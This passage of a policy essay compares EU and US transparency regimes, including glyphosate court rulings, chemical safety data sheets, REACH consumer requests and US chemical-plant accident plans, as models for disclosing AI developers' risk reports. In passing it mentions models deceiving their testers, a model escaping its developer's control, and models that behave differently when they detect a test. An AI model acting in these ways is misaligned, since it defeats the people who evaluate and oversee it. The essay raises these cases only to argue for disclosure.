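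The related case, decided the same day, shows the rule's limits. Greenpeace's Dutch branch and Pesticide Action Network Europe had asked the Commission for documents on the EU's first approval of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. The Commission released all of them except one volume of a draft assessment by Germany. That volume contained details such as glyphosate's chemical composition, impurities and manufacturing process.

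The General Court, a lower court, ruled for the campaigners in 2013 because parts of the volume had a sufficiently direct link to emissions. The Court of Justice set that ruling aside, holding that information must concern emissions or be relevant to them, and that a mere link is not enough. If it were, nearly any fact about a pesticide would qualify, since every ingredient has some connection to what ends up in the soil.

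The case went back to the General Court, which ruled against the campaigners in November 2018. According to Campbell and Burchi (2018), in *European Court Denies Appeal to Disclose Testing Information related to Glyphosate Authorization*, the judges pointed out that the EU approves an active substance, while member states approve the finished products. Those products can differ greatly in composition and use from the ones in the EU assessment, so the information had at most a link to actual emissions. Eight years after their 2010 request, the campaigners had to pay the legal costs and still did not have the volume.

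Some campaigners also feared that the 2016 limit would protect the most important studies from disclosure. GMWatch, a group critical of genetically modified crops and pesticides, pointed out that animal toxicity studies almost always use unrealistically high doses. A company could therefore have argued that these studies describe hypothetical emissions, even though regulators rely on them to decide how much of a substance people can safely consume.

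Two rulings of March 2019 made that argument much harder to make. Anthony Tweedale had asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for the two key toxicity studies it used to set a safe daily intake for glyphosate. Four members of the European Parliament, including Heidi Hautala, had asked for the methods and results sections of unpublished studies on whether glyphosate causes cancer. They wanted to understand why EFSA considered this unlikely when the World Health Organization's cancer research agency had reached a more worrying conclusion.

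EFSA refused both requests. According to a court press release in the European Ombudsman's *Judgments of the General Court* (2019), the agency argued that release could seriously harm the companies that had submitted the studies, that the studies did not relate to emissions, and that outsiders did not need them to check its assessment. The General Court annulled both refusals and stressed that the public has an interest in understanding how emissions could affect the environment.

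EFSA published the draft assessment report on glyphosate in March 2014. The report gave readers the regulator's summary, but they had to request the underlying studies. Tweedale made his request that year, and the ruling came about five years later. Since 2021, the EU has normally required such studies to be published.

### Asking the EU's own institutions

A person who wants a document from the Commission, the Council or the Parliament uses Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents. The Aarhus Regulation adds rules for environmental information. The institution has 15 working days to answer and can take 15 more for a very large request. If it refuses, the requester can file a second application, which at the Commission is handled by the central secretariat instead of the department that refused. If that also fails, the requester can complain for free to the European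 Ombudsman, who cannot force a release, or bring a case in the General Court.

Answers can take longer than the deadlines suggest. Emilio De Capitani, a frequent litigant on EU transparency, filed a second application on 19 May 2025, and the European Commission (2025) issued its decision on 3 December, more than six months later. The Brussels Times' *EU transparency complaints spike as Ombudsman warns of document delays* reports that in March 2024 the Parliament unanimously backed an Ombudsman report calling for faster answers.

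The European Commission received 6,434 first applications and 697 second applications in 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025* (2026). First applications have fallen by almost a quarter since 2021, while second applications have nearly doubled. The figures on requesters come from the *Annex to the Report from the Commission on the application in 2025* (2026).

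| Requester | Share of first applications | Share of second applications |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens who gave no occupation | 26.3% | 28.7% |
| Unknown | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Journalists | 15.2% | 21.1% |
| Companies and business associations | 10.7% | 7.0% |
| Universities and think tanks | 9.9% | 6.0% |
| Nongovernmental organizations | 8.3% | 17.8% |
| Law firms | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| Public authorities and members of the European Parliament | 3.4% | 3.0% |

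Journalists send a much larger share of requests than in the United States, where Kwoka put their share at under 3%. Companies do not dominate as they do at the US Food and Drug Administration. The comparison is rough, because the sender's occupation is unknown for almost half of the first applications, and some of the law firms and private citizens may be acting for businesses. Still, the figures suggest that a right open to everyone does not inevitably lead to commercial use.

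At the first stage, the Commission released 28.5% of the documents in full and 48.7% in part, and refused access to 22.8%. Requesters got wider access to about two-thirds of the documents that went to a second review, but there was only about one second application for every nine first ones. Nongovernmental organizations and journalists made up a larger share of second applicants than of first ones.

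Personal privacy accounted for 54.6% of the exemptions the Commission applied at the first stage, and commercial interests for 13.9%. Business information has a far smaller share in the US figures, which immigration files dominate. A request for an AI developer's document would probably go to the Commission's digital department, which contains the AI Office and received 5.6% of first applications in 2025.

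The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, seems to disclose a larger share of requested documents than the Commission. Agence Europe's *72% of documents listed in EU Council register were public* (2025) reports that the Council disclosed 8,504 of the 10,096 documents requested in 2024 at the first stage. One likely reason is that the Council mostly holds negotiating papers, while the Commission also holds files from companies and investigations. Academics were the largest identified group of requesters, at 23.9%. In 2025, the Council received 3,881 requests from 1,159 people and organizations (Council of the European Union, 2026), so repeat users made many of the requests.

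Outside review is available but limited. The Ombudsman closed 104 cases about access to Commission documents in 2025 and found maladministration in eight. One of these concerned a presumption of confidentiality, which lets an authority refuse a whole class of documents without examining each one. Requesters and others also brought 19 new court cases involving the Commission that year.

In December 2024, the Commission changed its rules for handling requests. ClientEarth, an environmental law organization, sued over the new rules in September 2025. In *Where transparency protects the climate*, an article for Transparency International EU, Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) reports ClientEarth's argument that the rules restrict access to certain official documents and let the Commission decide how much environmental information it shares. ClientEarth says this breaches the Aarhus Convention.

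The Commission points to another part of the same rules, which lists types of document it must make directly available to the public. The two positions are compatible, because an institution can publish more of the documents it chooses while making the rest harder to request. The court had not ruled by the end of 2025. In March 2026, the Parliament voted 602 to 9 for a report seeking an "ambitious" revision of the access rules, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for “ambitious” revision of rules on access to documents* (2026).

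### How access works in member states

National and local authorities hold most environmental files. Hafen's study for the EEB, which campaigns for wider access, updates a 2019 report. It reviews the law and illustrates it with cases from several countries. Hafen did not survey authorities or send test requests, so the study identifies recurring problems but cannot show how often they occur.

Delay is the problem Hafen stresses most. A local group may learn about a building project only after the bulldozers arrive, and a late answer is then no better than a refusal. Authorities can reduce such delays. In France, the commission on access to administrative documents began to prioritize environmental cases and cut its average reply time from 211 days in 2019 to 32 in 2023.

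Some authorities don't recognize that a document contains environmental information, so they apply the weaker rules for ordinary files. Others interpret the exemptions too broadly. Ireland's government withheld part of its records of cabinet discussions on greenhouse gas emissions as internal communications. The EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption for official proceedings covers only the final stages of decision-making, and only where national law makes them confidential.

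Sweden's chemicals agency refused to release information about the pesticide chlorpyrifos. The refusal led to a complaint in 2019 to the treaty's Compliance Committee, a group of volunteer legal experts that hears complaints from the public. The Committee criticized the refusal in draft findings in July 2025. *Aarhus Convention*, a post by Martins on the EEB's website, says the Committee now has more cases than it can handle, partly because governments have not paid enough in voluntary contributions.

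Fees can also deter requests. A Moldovan state agency asked an environmental group for the equivalent of €35,700 for data on the flow and water quality of one river. In 2021, the Committee found that an authority may charge for real costs such as copying, but not for access itself, and that a fee must not deter requests.

Hafen proposes publishing more by default, including every answer to a request, but published information can be incomplete or hard to use. The EU's online portal on industrial pollution covers about 60,000 installations but does not let users easily compare a plant's emissions with the limits in its permit. Norway's version shows the two side by side. Ireland puts its environmental impact assessments on one website, but the data there is incomplete. A right to request information lets people ask for a missing file, but only if they notice it is missing.

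### Could an AI document count?

Some documents about AI clearly contain environmental information, such as a permit for a data centre's backup generators that describes emissions into the air. A model's risk report mostly does not contain such information, because findings such as the model deceiving its testers do not concern air, water or soil.

The hardest case is a finding that a model could help someone release a dangerous pathogen. A requester could argue that this concerns human health and a threat that would travel through air or water. An authority might accept that argument, since the definition of environmental information is broad. But the emissions rule would probably not help the requester, because the release would depend on someone committing a crime with the model, which few judges would see as normal use. The authority would then weigh the developer's commercial secrets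 against disclosure, and could also refuse on security grounds.

*Dawn of a new information frontier* (Whittaker and Weaver, 2025) considers how AI could help people and officials use the right to environmental information, or take over their role, and whether using AI in this way complies with the Aarhus Convention's procedures. The paper treats AI as a tool for handling environmental information and does not settle whether a document about an AI model is itself environmental information.

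Data centres have produced a more direct conflict over public access to environmental information. Under EU energy-efficiency law, operators of larger data centres report figures such as energy and water use to a European database, but the public sees only aggregates. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov cites reporting by the journalism group Investigate Europe that crucial information on data centres' environmental impact stayed secret after the industry lobbied for confidentiality. Martins writes, without giving figures, that authorities routinely refuse requests about these impacts on grounds of "security" or "competition".

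Energy and water use almost certainly count as environmental information, but it is less clear that they count as emissions. Waste heat and generator exhaust are releases into the environment, while electricity consumption causes emissions mainly at a power station elsewhere. A court could treat that as the kind of indirect link that was not enough in the glyphosate case. Even then, national authorities would have to weigh the public interest in each case, which is hard to reconcile with blanket secrecy for every site.

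The emissions rule may not cover even a data centre's electricity bill, so it is unlikely to give the public access to a model's risk report. A legislature that wanted similar protection for AI safety information would have to write a new rule.

### What an emissions rule for AI would have to name

The new rule would first need an equivalent of an emission. "Information on risks" would be too vague, because every page of a risk report has some link to risk, and the glyphosate case shows that courts may not accept a mere link as enough. A more workable rule would list specific facts, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, the rate at which safeguards fail, and incidents in which a model caused harm.

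The law would also have to define realistic conditions. Developers often test a model with its safeguards removed to find out what it could do at worst. For a model that anyone can download, removing the safeguards is a realistic form of misuse, so the law would have to cover foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. Otherwise, a company could compare such a test to a pesticide study at an excessive dose and call the result hypothetical. The Court's wording on the worst realistic conditions would be a good starting point for the definition.

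The pesticide cases concern products that people release outdoors, and a court might decide that a model a company uses only internally involves no equivalent release. Such a model could still escape its developer's control or help to build a more dangerous successor.

The rule should also distinguish information about a model's effects from information about how it was made. The glyphosate rulings offer a rough guide, since the campaigners lost their case for the composition and impurities, while the members of Parliament won theirs for the methods and results of safety studies. An AI developer could keep its model weights and training methods secret but would have to release test results, with enough detail about the tests for outsiders to judge them.

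Finally, the rule would have to state which exemptions it overrides. If it overrode only commercial secrecy, public security would remain a ground for refusal, with good reason in the case of instructions that would help someone build a weapon. But a developer that can no longer call a passage a trade secret has an incentive to call it a security risk, so someone independent of the developer would need to read the full passage and decide whether that claim is true.

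## Chemical safety data sheets and the consumer's right to ask

Chemical safety law gives different people different amounts of information about the same substance. A factory that buys a solvent receives a safety data sheet on its dangers without asking. A doctor treating a worker exposed to the solvent can demand the name of an ingredient that the sheet leaves out. A European shopper who wants to know whether a raincoat contains a hazardous chemical has to ask the seller and may wait 45 days for an answer. All three rules apply directly to companies.

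### What a data sheet contains and who receives it

A safety data sheet is a document in which the supplier of a hazardous chemical describes its dangers and explains how to handle it safely. Sheets in the United States and the EU have the same 16 sections, which come from a United Nations system for classifying and labelling chemicals.

| Sections | Headings | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Identification; hazards; composition and ingredients | Knowing what the product is and what harm it can do |
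| 4–6 | First aid; firefighting; accidental release | Emergencies |
| 7–8 | Handling and storage; exposure controls and protective equipment | Everyday work |
| 9–11 | Physical and chemical properties; stability and reactivity; toxicology | Technical assessment |
| 12–15 | Ecology; disposal; transport; regulation | Duties outside the workplace |
| 16 | Other information, such as the date of the last revision | Checking whether the sheet is current |

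The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does not enforce sections 12 to 15 of a safety data sheet, because other agencies cover those subjects.

A US manufacturer or importer must send a safety data sheet to a business customer with the first shipment, and again with the first shipment after an update. Distributors must pass it on. In the EU, suppliers must provide the sheet free of charge by the first delivery. If important new information about the hazards appears, they must send the revised sheet to everyone they have supplied in the past 12 months.

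The employer must then keep the sheet within workers' reach. An older text of the US rule, reproduced by the legal website Chan Robles, requires laboratories to keep the sheets "readily accessible during each workshift" to employees in their work areas. A worker who has just spilled a chemical should not have to ask a manager for the sheet and wait.

Suppliers deliver safety data sheets automatically to a defined group. As with publication, the recipients don't have to ask for the document or even know that it exists. But the supplier has to provide the sheet only to its business customers and, through them, to their workers. Household customers usually get just the label, and people who live near a chemical plant have to rely on other documents, such as its accident plan. Many suppliers also post their sheets online, largely by choice.

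Automatic delivery solves the problem of timing, because the sheet arrives with the chemical. It also reaches the people most exposed to the danger, few of whom would file a request. AI developers could deliver model reports to their business customers in the same way. The EU AI Act already has a documentation form for downstream providers, which build systems on another company's model. Journalists, researchers and the general public would still need publication or a right to ask.

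### How a doctor or a worker gets a secret ingredient

Paragraph (i) of OSHA's Hazard Communication Standard, the US rule on data sheets, also contains a detailed procedure for trade secrets. According to OSHAcademy's training course *Hazard Communication Program*, a supplier may leave a chemical's name and its exact concentration or concentration range out of section 3 of the data sheet.

A supplier that withholds information as a trade secret must be able to support that claim. The sheet must state that something is missing and still describe the chemical's properties and effects. Under a 2024 revision of the standard, a supplier that keeps a concentration secret must also give one of the broad ranges set in the rule. A reader might therefore learn that an unnamed ingredient damages the liver and makes up between 10% and 30% of the product.

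In a medical emergency, the supplier or employer must reveal the secret immediately to the doctor or nurse treating the patient. NOAA's *Chemical Hazard Communication Summary*, training material from a US science agency, says the clinician decides whether there is an emergency. The company can ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement only afterwards, once circumstances permit. The clinician may pass the information on only as the patient's care requires. LSU Law's *Trade Secrets* adds that disclosing it for any other reason would be illegal in most states, even if the clinician had not signed an agreement.

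Outside an emergency, the requester must apply in writing. EC&M's *Hazard Communication System Citation Prevention*, an article in a magazine for electrical contractors, lists doctors, nurses, industrial hygienists and toxicologists among those who can apply. The request must describe at least one of seven health needs:

- assessing the hazards of the chemicals to which workers will be exposed
- measuring workers' exposure
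- giving medical check-ups to exposed workers
- treating them
- choosing protective equipment
- designing controls such as ventilation
- studying the health effects of exposure

The requester must also explain why the chemical's identity is essential and why other information, such as its effects or how to monitor exposure, would not be enough. They must describe how they will protect the secret, and must sign an agreement to use it only for the stated health need. The agreement may include legal remedies for a breach, but the company cannot demand a bond in advance.

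Workers and their representatives can use this procedure too. The original 1983 rule limited it to health professionals, and the United Steelworkers, a trade union, challenged the rule in court. In May 1985 a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but ordered changes to the definition of a trade secret and to workers' access. OSHA (1985) made those changes that November.

A company that refuses a written request must reply in writing within 30 days, with evidence that the information is a trade secret, specific reasons for the refusal, and an explanation of how other information could meet the health need. The requester can then refer the refusal to OSHA. If OSHA finds that the secret is not genuine, or that the requester has a real need and can protect the information, it can cite the company. It can also set extra conditions if an ordinary confidentiality agreement would not protect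 the secret well enough. The procedure never gives access to secret information about how a company makes the product.

Unlike Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act, the workplace rule lets a health need override a trade secret, but it forbids the recipient from sharing the secret with the public. A doctor can use the information to treat one patient, and a union can use it to protect one group of workers, but neither can use it to warn customers elsewhere.

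EC&M advises readers that they probably won't need the trade secret, because the sheet already covers the chemical's properties and effects. The main strength of this arrangement is that the supplier can withhold some of the formula but must still disclose the hazards. A rule that drew the same line for AI risk documents could also require developers to give a range wherever they withhold an exact test score.

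OSHA's emergency procedure is harder to copy for AI. A hospital or government laboratory dealing with an attack planned with a model's help might urgently need a redacted passage about what the model can explain. But OSHA could rely on licensed professionals, who already have legal duties of secrecy and can lose their licences. People who evaluate AI models have no such licence, so a legislature would have to name the bodies entitled to demand a passage and set the penalties for leaking it.

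### The shopper's right under REACH

REACH is the EU's main regulation on chemicals, in force since 2007. Under REACH, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) keeps a list of "substances of very high concern", which may, for example, cause cancer, harm fertility, or persist in the environment and build up in living things. ECHA usually adds to the list twice a year. In May 2023 the list had 233 entries.

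Article 33 covers "articles", which are mostly solid objects such as clothes, furniture, toys and electronics. If an article contains more than 0.1% of a listed substance by weight, its supplier (who can be the manufacturer, the importer or the shop) must tell business customers without being asked, but has to tell consumers only if they ask. The supplier then has 45 days to reply to the consumer, free of charge. It must give at least the name of the substance and any available information needed to use the product safely.

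Lawmakers hoped that shoppers would avoid products containing these substances and that manufacturers would then replace them. LIFE AskREACH's *Your Right-to-Know About Hazardous Ingredients* (2023), the final report of an EU-funded project to make the right easier to use, points out two weaknesses in the design: few shoppers will wait up to 45 days before deciding whether to buy a pair of shoes, and the supplier has to answer only if the product contains a listed substance above the threshold.

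The second weakness is that customers cannot tell what it means when a shop does not reply. The product may be free of listed substances, the shop may not know, or the shop may be breaking the law. A right to ask for AI risk documents would have the same flaw if a developer with nothing to disclose could stay silent. To avoid this, the law would have to require an answer to every request, even if the answer is "we did not run this test" or "we ran it and found nothing".

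### How retailers answered

The best-known test of Article 33 is *The Fight to Know?*, a 2010 report by the EEB, which later commissioned Hafen's study. According to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *EU Retailers Fail to Reply to Right to Know Requests from Consumers* (2010), the EEB and four of its members sent 158 requests to 60 European retailers between April and August 2010.

Half the requests received no reply and only 22% received an adequate one, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tesco caught breaching EU rules on harmful chemicals*. Tesco, Carrefour and Toys R Us were among the retailers that left requests unanswered. Many retailers admitted that they could not find the product on their inventory or could not get the information from their suppliers.

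The test shows fairly clearly that an ordinary customer could not count on an answer, although 60 retailers are a small sample and the EEB campaigns for stricter chemicals rules. By itself, the test is weak evidence of how many retailers broke the law, because some of the half that did not answer may have had nothing to declare. But the campaign group WECF noted that many of the products did contain listed substances, which can harm reproduction.

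Official inspections measure compliance better because inspectors can check what a product contains. LIFE AskREACH cites inspections in 15 EU countries in which 12% of the articles contained listed substances. Of the suppliers of those articles, 56% provided the required information inadequately or not at all. ECHA reports that in a 2017 and 2018 campaign covering nearly 700 consumer articles, 89% of cases involved suppliers who did not pass on information about listed substances to the next business in the chain.

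The problem therefore begins in the supply chain, long before a customer writes to a shop. A retailer may sell thousands of products, each assembled from parts that other companies made, and if one supplier doesn't provide information, every later business is left without an answer. A UK government study, *Review of Article 33 duties on suppliers to provide information*, observes that the right rests on the assumption that suppliers have the information or can get it. In a survey of 183 companies by the AskREACH partners, 42% had received consumer requests, and nearly half of those did not have what they needed to respond immediately. The companies were not a representative sample, but their answers match what the retailers told the EEB.

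AI developers are in a much better position to answer than a shoe shop, since they run the tests and write the reports themselves. A company that builds a product on someone else's model is more like the shop. If its customers had a right to ask about the model's dangers, it could pass on only what the developer had told it.

### An app for asking, and how few people used it

A phone app might help if people do not ask because asking is a nuisance. The AskREACH project tested this idea on a large scale. From 2017 to 2023, 20 organizations in 13 EU countries, led by the German Environment Agency, built an app called Scan4Chem and a database for it. A shopper scans a product's barcode, and the app displays whatever the manufacturer has entered in the database. If there is no entry, the shopper can use the app to send the company a request under Article 33. Once the company enters its answer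 in the database, every later user can see it without having to ask.

*Enabling REACH Consumer Information Rights on Chemicals in Articles by IT-Tools*, a leaflet from the LIFE AskREACH project, predicted about 3 million downloads and 30 million requests.

| | Expected | January 2021 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 3 million | 60,000 | 146,500 |
| Requests | 30 million | 14,000 | 50,000 |
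| Companies that received requests | – | 11,500 | 38,500 |
| Share of requests or companies without a reply | – | over half | about half |

The January 2021 figures come from a presentation by LIFE AskREACH (2021). The final count leaves out another 27,800 requests sent through ToxFox, a German app connected to the same database. Even including those, the project received about 0.3% of the requests it had expected, despite nearly 1,200 public events, advertising on trains and a campaign with social media influencers.

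The partners attribute some of the shortfall to the pandemic, which moved shopping online, where products often have no barcode to scan. They also cite the war in Ukraine, which drew attention away from the subject. These explanations are plausible but can hardly account for a gap of this size. In interviews, users also said they disliked the 45-day wait and doubted that the company would reply at all. Many people who found no information on a product did not send a request.

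Lack of awareness was a bigger obstacle than lack of interest. In the project's last survey of its users, 94% were concerned or very concerned about problematic chemicals in products, yet 71% had not known about their right to ask before they used the app. Awareness is probably lower among the general public, since these respondents had chosen to install an app about chemicals. In an EU survey of more than 28,000 people, reported by ChemistryViews in 2017, only 45% felt well informed about the potential dangers of chemicals.

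Companies had little reason to fill the database while so few people asked for information. By the end, 349 suppliers had registered, but only some had entered any information. Several told the partners that it was easier to answer the few requests directly than to keep thousands of entries up to date. The app therefore had little to display, which discouraged users, who then sent fewer requests.

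The project also bought products and had them analysed. Of 225 articles from ordinary shops, 36 contained a listed substance above the 0.1% threshold, and 25 of those contained substances so restricted that the article should not have been on sale. Of 74 articles chosen at random from the database, only one was above the threshold. The companies that volunteered information seem to have been mostly those whose products rarely exceeded it. Voluntary publication by AI developers could mislead in the same way if the most careful companies supply most of the documents.

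The app has remained available since the project ended. By August 2026, however, several partners had ended their contracts and the app was no longer available in some countries, according to *Chemicals in articles EU LIFE project AskREACH*, a page of the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt).

### A public database that may close

During the AskREACH project, the EU also tried publication. A 2018 change to its waste law created SCIP, a database of substances of concern in products, which ECHA runs. Since January 2021, any company that makes, assembles, imports or distributes an article containing more than 0.1% of a listed substance has had to report the article there. An entry identifies the substance and gives its concentration range, its location in the article and instructions for safe use. Anyone can search the database. It is mainly meant to help recycling companies safely handle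 hazardous materials in discarded products, but it is also meant for consumers.

SCIP removes the 45-day wait and the risk that a shop will ignore a request. But companies report only articles that contain listed substances, so a sofa may be missing from SCIP either because it is free of them or because its maker failed to report it. The AskREACH database let companies declare that a product had nothing above the threshold, but the new legal duty made them less willing to maintain a second, voluntary database.

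In December 2025 the European Commission proposed ending the duty to report to SCIP. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives several reasons. Few people visit the database, perhaps because most cannot understand the data. Reporting is complicated and expensive, especially because of the IT systems it requires, and it partly duplicates what suppliers must already tell their business customers under Article 33. Compliance and enforcement are also weak. The Commission expects labels and digital product passports, which are electronic records linked to individual products, to provide the information instead. It estimates that its changes to the waste law as a whole would save €225 million. ECHA would keep the data it already has.

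Low use is a serious objection to the database, since one that neither recyclers nor shoppers consult has little value however complete it is. Low compliance is a weaker objection, because governments could enforce the duty. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were highly specific and left little choice, yet improving the database was an obvious alternative. FEAD, a European association of waste management companies, wants that alternative, with simpler reporting and a database its members can use in their daily work. The EEB's *Environmental Omnibus* objects that the proposal leaves a major gap for waste management, with no immediate plan for a replacement system.

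The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 24 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). By mid-October the Council and the Parliament were negotiating a final text, according to the automated legislation tracker BILL (*Simplification of some requirements and reduction of administrative burden*, 2026). Both still had to formally adopt that text before it could become law. The proposal does not change Article 33, so if SCIP stops growing before the passports arrive, shoppers will again depend mainly on asking.

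The history of SCIP suggests that publication alone does not necessarily inform people, but it is only weak evidence against publishing AI risk documents. SCIP holds technical entries on a very wide range of ordinary products, most of which nobody has a particular reason to look up, whereas frontier developers' risk reports are few and already have eager readers.

### What a fixed format can and cannot do

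Data sheets are useful largely because they all have the same layout. A nurse who knows that first aid is in section 4 can find it on any supplier's sheet. A supplier cannot quietly skip an awkward subject, because readers would see the empty heading. Buyers can compare two products line by line, and software can read thousands of sheets at once.

Unlike chemical safety data sheets, system cards from different AI developers have no common layout. If they all used the same headings for dangerous-capability tests, safeguard failures and internal use, a reader could quickly see which companies had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

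A data sheet can follow the format and still be wrong. The supplier writes it, and normally no authority approves it before it is sent out. In REF-11, a joint project on data sheets, inspectors across Europe found faults in roughly a third of the sheets they checked. Online sellers, who have a different duty to display certain hazard information in their offers, seem to do worse. *Selling Chemicals Online*, an article by the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific, reports that ECHA found most of that information non-compliant.

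An incorrect sheet can do more harm than a missing one, because the standard layout makes it look reliable and every business down the supply chain may copy the mistake. Finding such errors requires testing the product, as the AskREACH partners did with their 225 purchases. Checking an AI risk report would similarly require an outside evaluator with access to the model as well as the report.

The sheet also gives conclusions with little of the evidence behind them. Its toxicology section summarizes a chemical's known effects, but a scientist who doubts the summary needs the original studies, as the people who went to court over glyphosate did. A standard form for AI models could leave readers with risk ratings they cannot check.

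The same data sheet has to serve firefighters, toxicologists and warehouse workers, but much of the technical language will mean little to the warehouse workers. There were similar complaints about the answers consumers received under Article 33. The AskREACH partners found that these replies often contained information that was misleading or that consumers could not interpret correctly.

Chemicals are also easier to compare than AI models. Laboratories have standard methods for measuring a liquid's flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can catch fire, so the figures on two sheets mean the same thing. AI developers often design their own tests, so two results under the same heading may measure different abilities. Agreeing on common headings would be fairly quick, but standardising the tests would take much longer.

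A fixed list of headings can also miss a new kind of danger, so the US format requires suppliers to mention hazards that fit none of the official classes. A form for AI models would need a similar entry, because a list drawn up a few years ago might well have left out models that behave differently when they detect a test.

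## Accident plans of US chemical plants: reading rooms and requests by neighbours

About 11,500 sites in the United States hold enough of a dangerous chemical that federal law requires them to estimate how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach. They include refineries, chemical factories, food manufacturers and farm suppliers. Each one sends its estimate to the government in an accident plan. People who live nearby have an interest in that estimate, but someone planning an attack might too. Since 1999 the government has tried to inform neighbours without helping attackers, using reading rooms, requests to the plants and a public website.

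### What a plan contains

Congress added section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act in 1990 to prevent sudden releases of dangerous chemicals and limit the damage when they happen. It requires the owner of any site that holds more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance to send EPA a risk management plan. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change the rules, the plan covers the site's hazards, accident history, precautions and emergency arrangements.

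The most sensitive part is the off-site consequence analysis, which estimates the harm outside the plant. The owner assumes a worst-case release and calculates how far away the cloud, heat or blast could cause serious short-term harm. eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), the official rules on access to these analyses, defines the "vulnerable zone" as a circle of that radius around the plant. An actual release would probably reach only some of the people inside the circle.

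The accident plan of a Philadelphia refinery that exploded in 2019 described a possible release of 143,262 pounds of hydrogen fluoride in ten minutes, forming a cloud that could travel more than seven miles and affect over a million people. *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), filed by the environmental law group Earthjustice and about a dozen other organizations, cites a news report that many nearby residents did not know how dangerous the explosion was.

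### The 1999 law and the reading rooms

EPA always meant the plans to be public, because it expected that neighbours and local officials who knew about a hazard would press the plant to reduce it. In the late 1990s it intended to put the complete plans on the internet. The FBI and other security agencies objected that a searchable national collection of worst-case scenarios would help terrorists choose targets. EPA agreed to keep the scenarios off its website, but anyone could still have requested them under FOIA and posted them elsewhere.

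Soon after the first plans arrived in June 1999, Congress removed their worst-case analyses from FOIA through the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which President Clinton signed on August 5. The rest of each plan remained available. The law also required plants that had submitted plans to hold a public meeting by February 5, 2000. FindLaw's *Don't Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans* calls this requirement a surprise.

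Congress also wanted the government to study the risks and benefits of putting the analyses online before it wrote permanent rules. The Department of Justice assessed the risks, EPA assessed the benefits, and both reported in April 2000. The Department found that collecting scattered public data in one place helps criminals identify targets. It counted over 7,000 toxic worst-case scenarios, almost half the total, in which more than 1,000 people lived within reach of the release. That figure appears in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026), comments for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network that campaigns for public access to environmental data. EPA found that publishing the plans, including the worst-case analyses, would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents significantly. Both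 findings could be correct, but neither report measured the two effects on a common scale.

EPA and the Department of Justice issued a compromise in August 2000 that is still in force. Anyone may read the analyses on paper in a federal reading room, usually by appointment. Visitors show government photo identification, sign in, and certify that they have not seen the analyses of more than ten plants that month. They may take notes but may not copy or remove anything. People who prove where they live or work may also read the analyses for every plant that could affect the district of their local emergency planning committee, the body that prepares for chemical accidents there.

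At the limit of ten plants a month, one person would need about 96 years to see the plans for every plant in the country. This makes it very hard to compile a national list of targets but hardly affects someone worried about one refinery.

The rules restrict the format of the information more than its content. Local officials may tell residents the results of an analysis, in speech or in writing, as long as they do not reproduce the plan's pages or EPA's database. Officials who improperly hand out the pages can face criminal penalties. A company may publish its own analysis. EPA also runs an online lookup where people can enter an address to learn whether it might lie in a vulnerable zone.

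### The right to ask a plant

In January 2017 EPA added a right for any member of the public to request hazard information from the plant itself, which had 45 days to provide it. EPA repealed the right in December 2019, saying it had given too little weight to security.

A 2024 rule restored the right to request information from a plant for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of its fence. EPA chose that distance because 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic releases are six miles or less. Primatech, a consultancy, notes that the limit was also meant to reduce the security risk of giving the whole public anonymous access.

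According to the text in J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program*, the plant must tell these neighbours which regulated substances it holds and give them the safety data sheets, five years of accident history and a summary of its emergency arrangements. It must also disclose planned emergency exercises and certain safety recommendations it has declined, and keep a record for five years of who asked. It does not have to give them the worst-case analysis, so a neighbour who wants to know how far a chemical cloud could travel has to visit a reading room or ask an official.

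The six-mile limit also excludes some people who live near plants whose worst-case zones extend beyond six miles. Someone living six and a half miles from the Philadelphia refinery would have been inside its worst-case zone but too far away to make a request.

There is no track record of how plants respond to requests. eCFR lists a separate compliance date for the request right, and *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, an alert by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, says most of the 2024 rule's compliance dates were still more than two years away in early 2025. Plants therefore do not have to answer before 2027. EPA repealed the 2017 version before its main compliance dates, so that version provides no track record either. European retailers ignored half of the EEB's requests about chemicals in products, so some plants may not reply.

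### The public data tool

When EPA finished the 2024 rule, it also launched the Public Data Tool, a website where anyone could see the plants on a map and search most of the contents of their plans, but not the worst-case analyses. In January 2025 a coalition of industry groups asked the new head of EPA, Lee Zeldin, to shut it down immediately, citing security. EPA took it offline on April 18, 2025, without an announcement, according to Earthjustice. EPA replaced the site with a notice that it was evaluating and improving the tool.

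EPA continued to release copies of the same database under FOIA after the data came off the web, including in October, November and December 2025 and in January and April 2026. An attacker with some technical skill can still search the whole country, but families who used to look at a map now have to work with a large database. The removal has probably hindered ordinary users more than it has hindered anyone planning an attack. In 2022, EPA acknowledged that keeping the data off the web could violate FOIA's "rule of three" on often-requested records.

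On February 24, 2026, EPA proposed to bring back a reduced version of the tool and to abolish neighbours' right to request information from a plant. The new version would still show substances, data sheets, past accidents and emergency information, but users could search only by county or plant name, and there would be no map. EPA argues that a website would treat all plants alike and give the public more certainty about what is available. It estimates that ending the 2024 information requirements would save plants $12.8 million a year. Chernila and Pacenza calculate that this is only about $1,112 per plant.

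Earthjustice welcomes a permanent website but wants to keep the map, which helps people in large counties find the plants closest to them. It also wants to keep the right to ask a plant for information, because some residents would think of contacting the plant but would never hear of the website. The plant could reply with a link. Earthjustice also points out that other residents may be wary of contacting the company, and the website works better for them.

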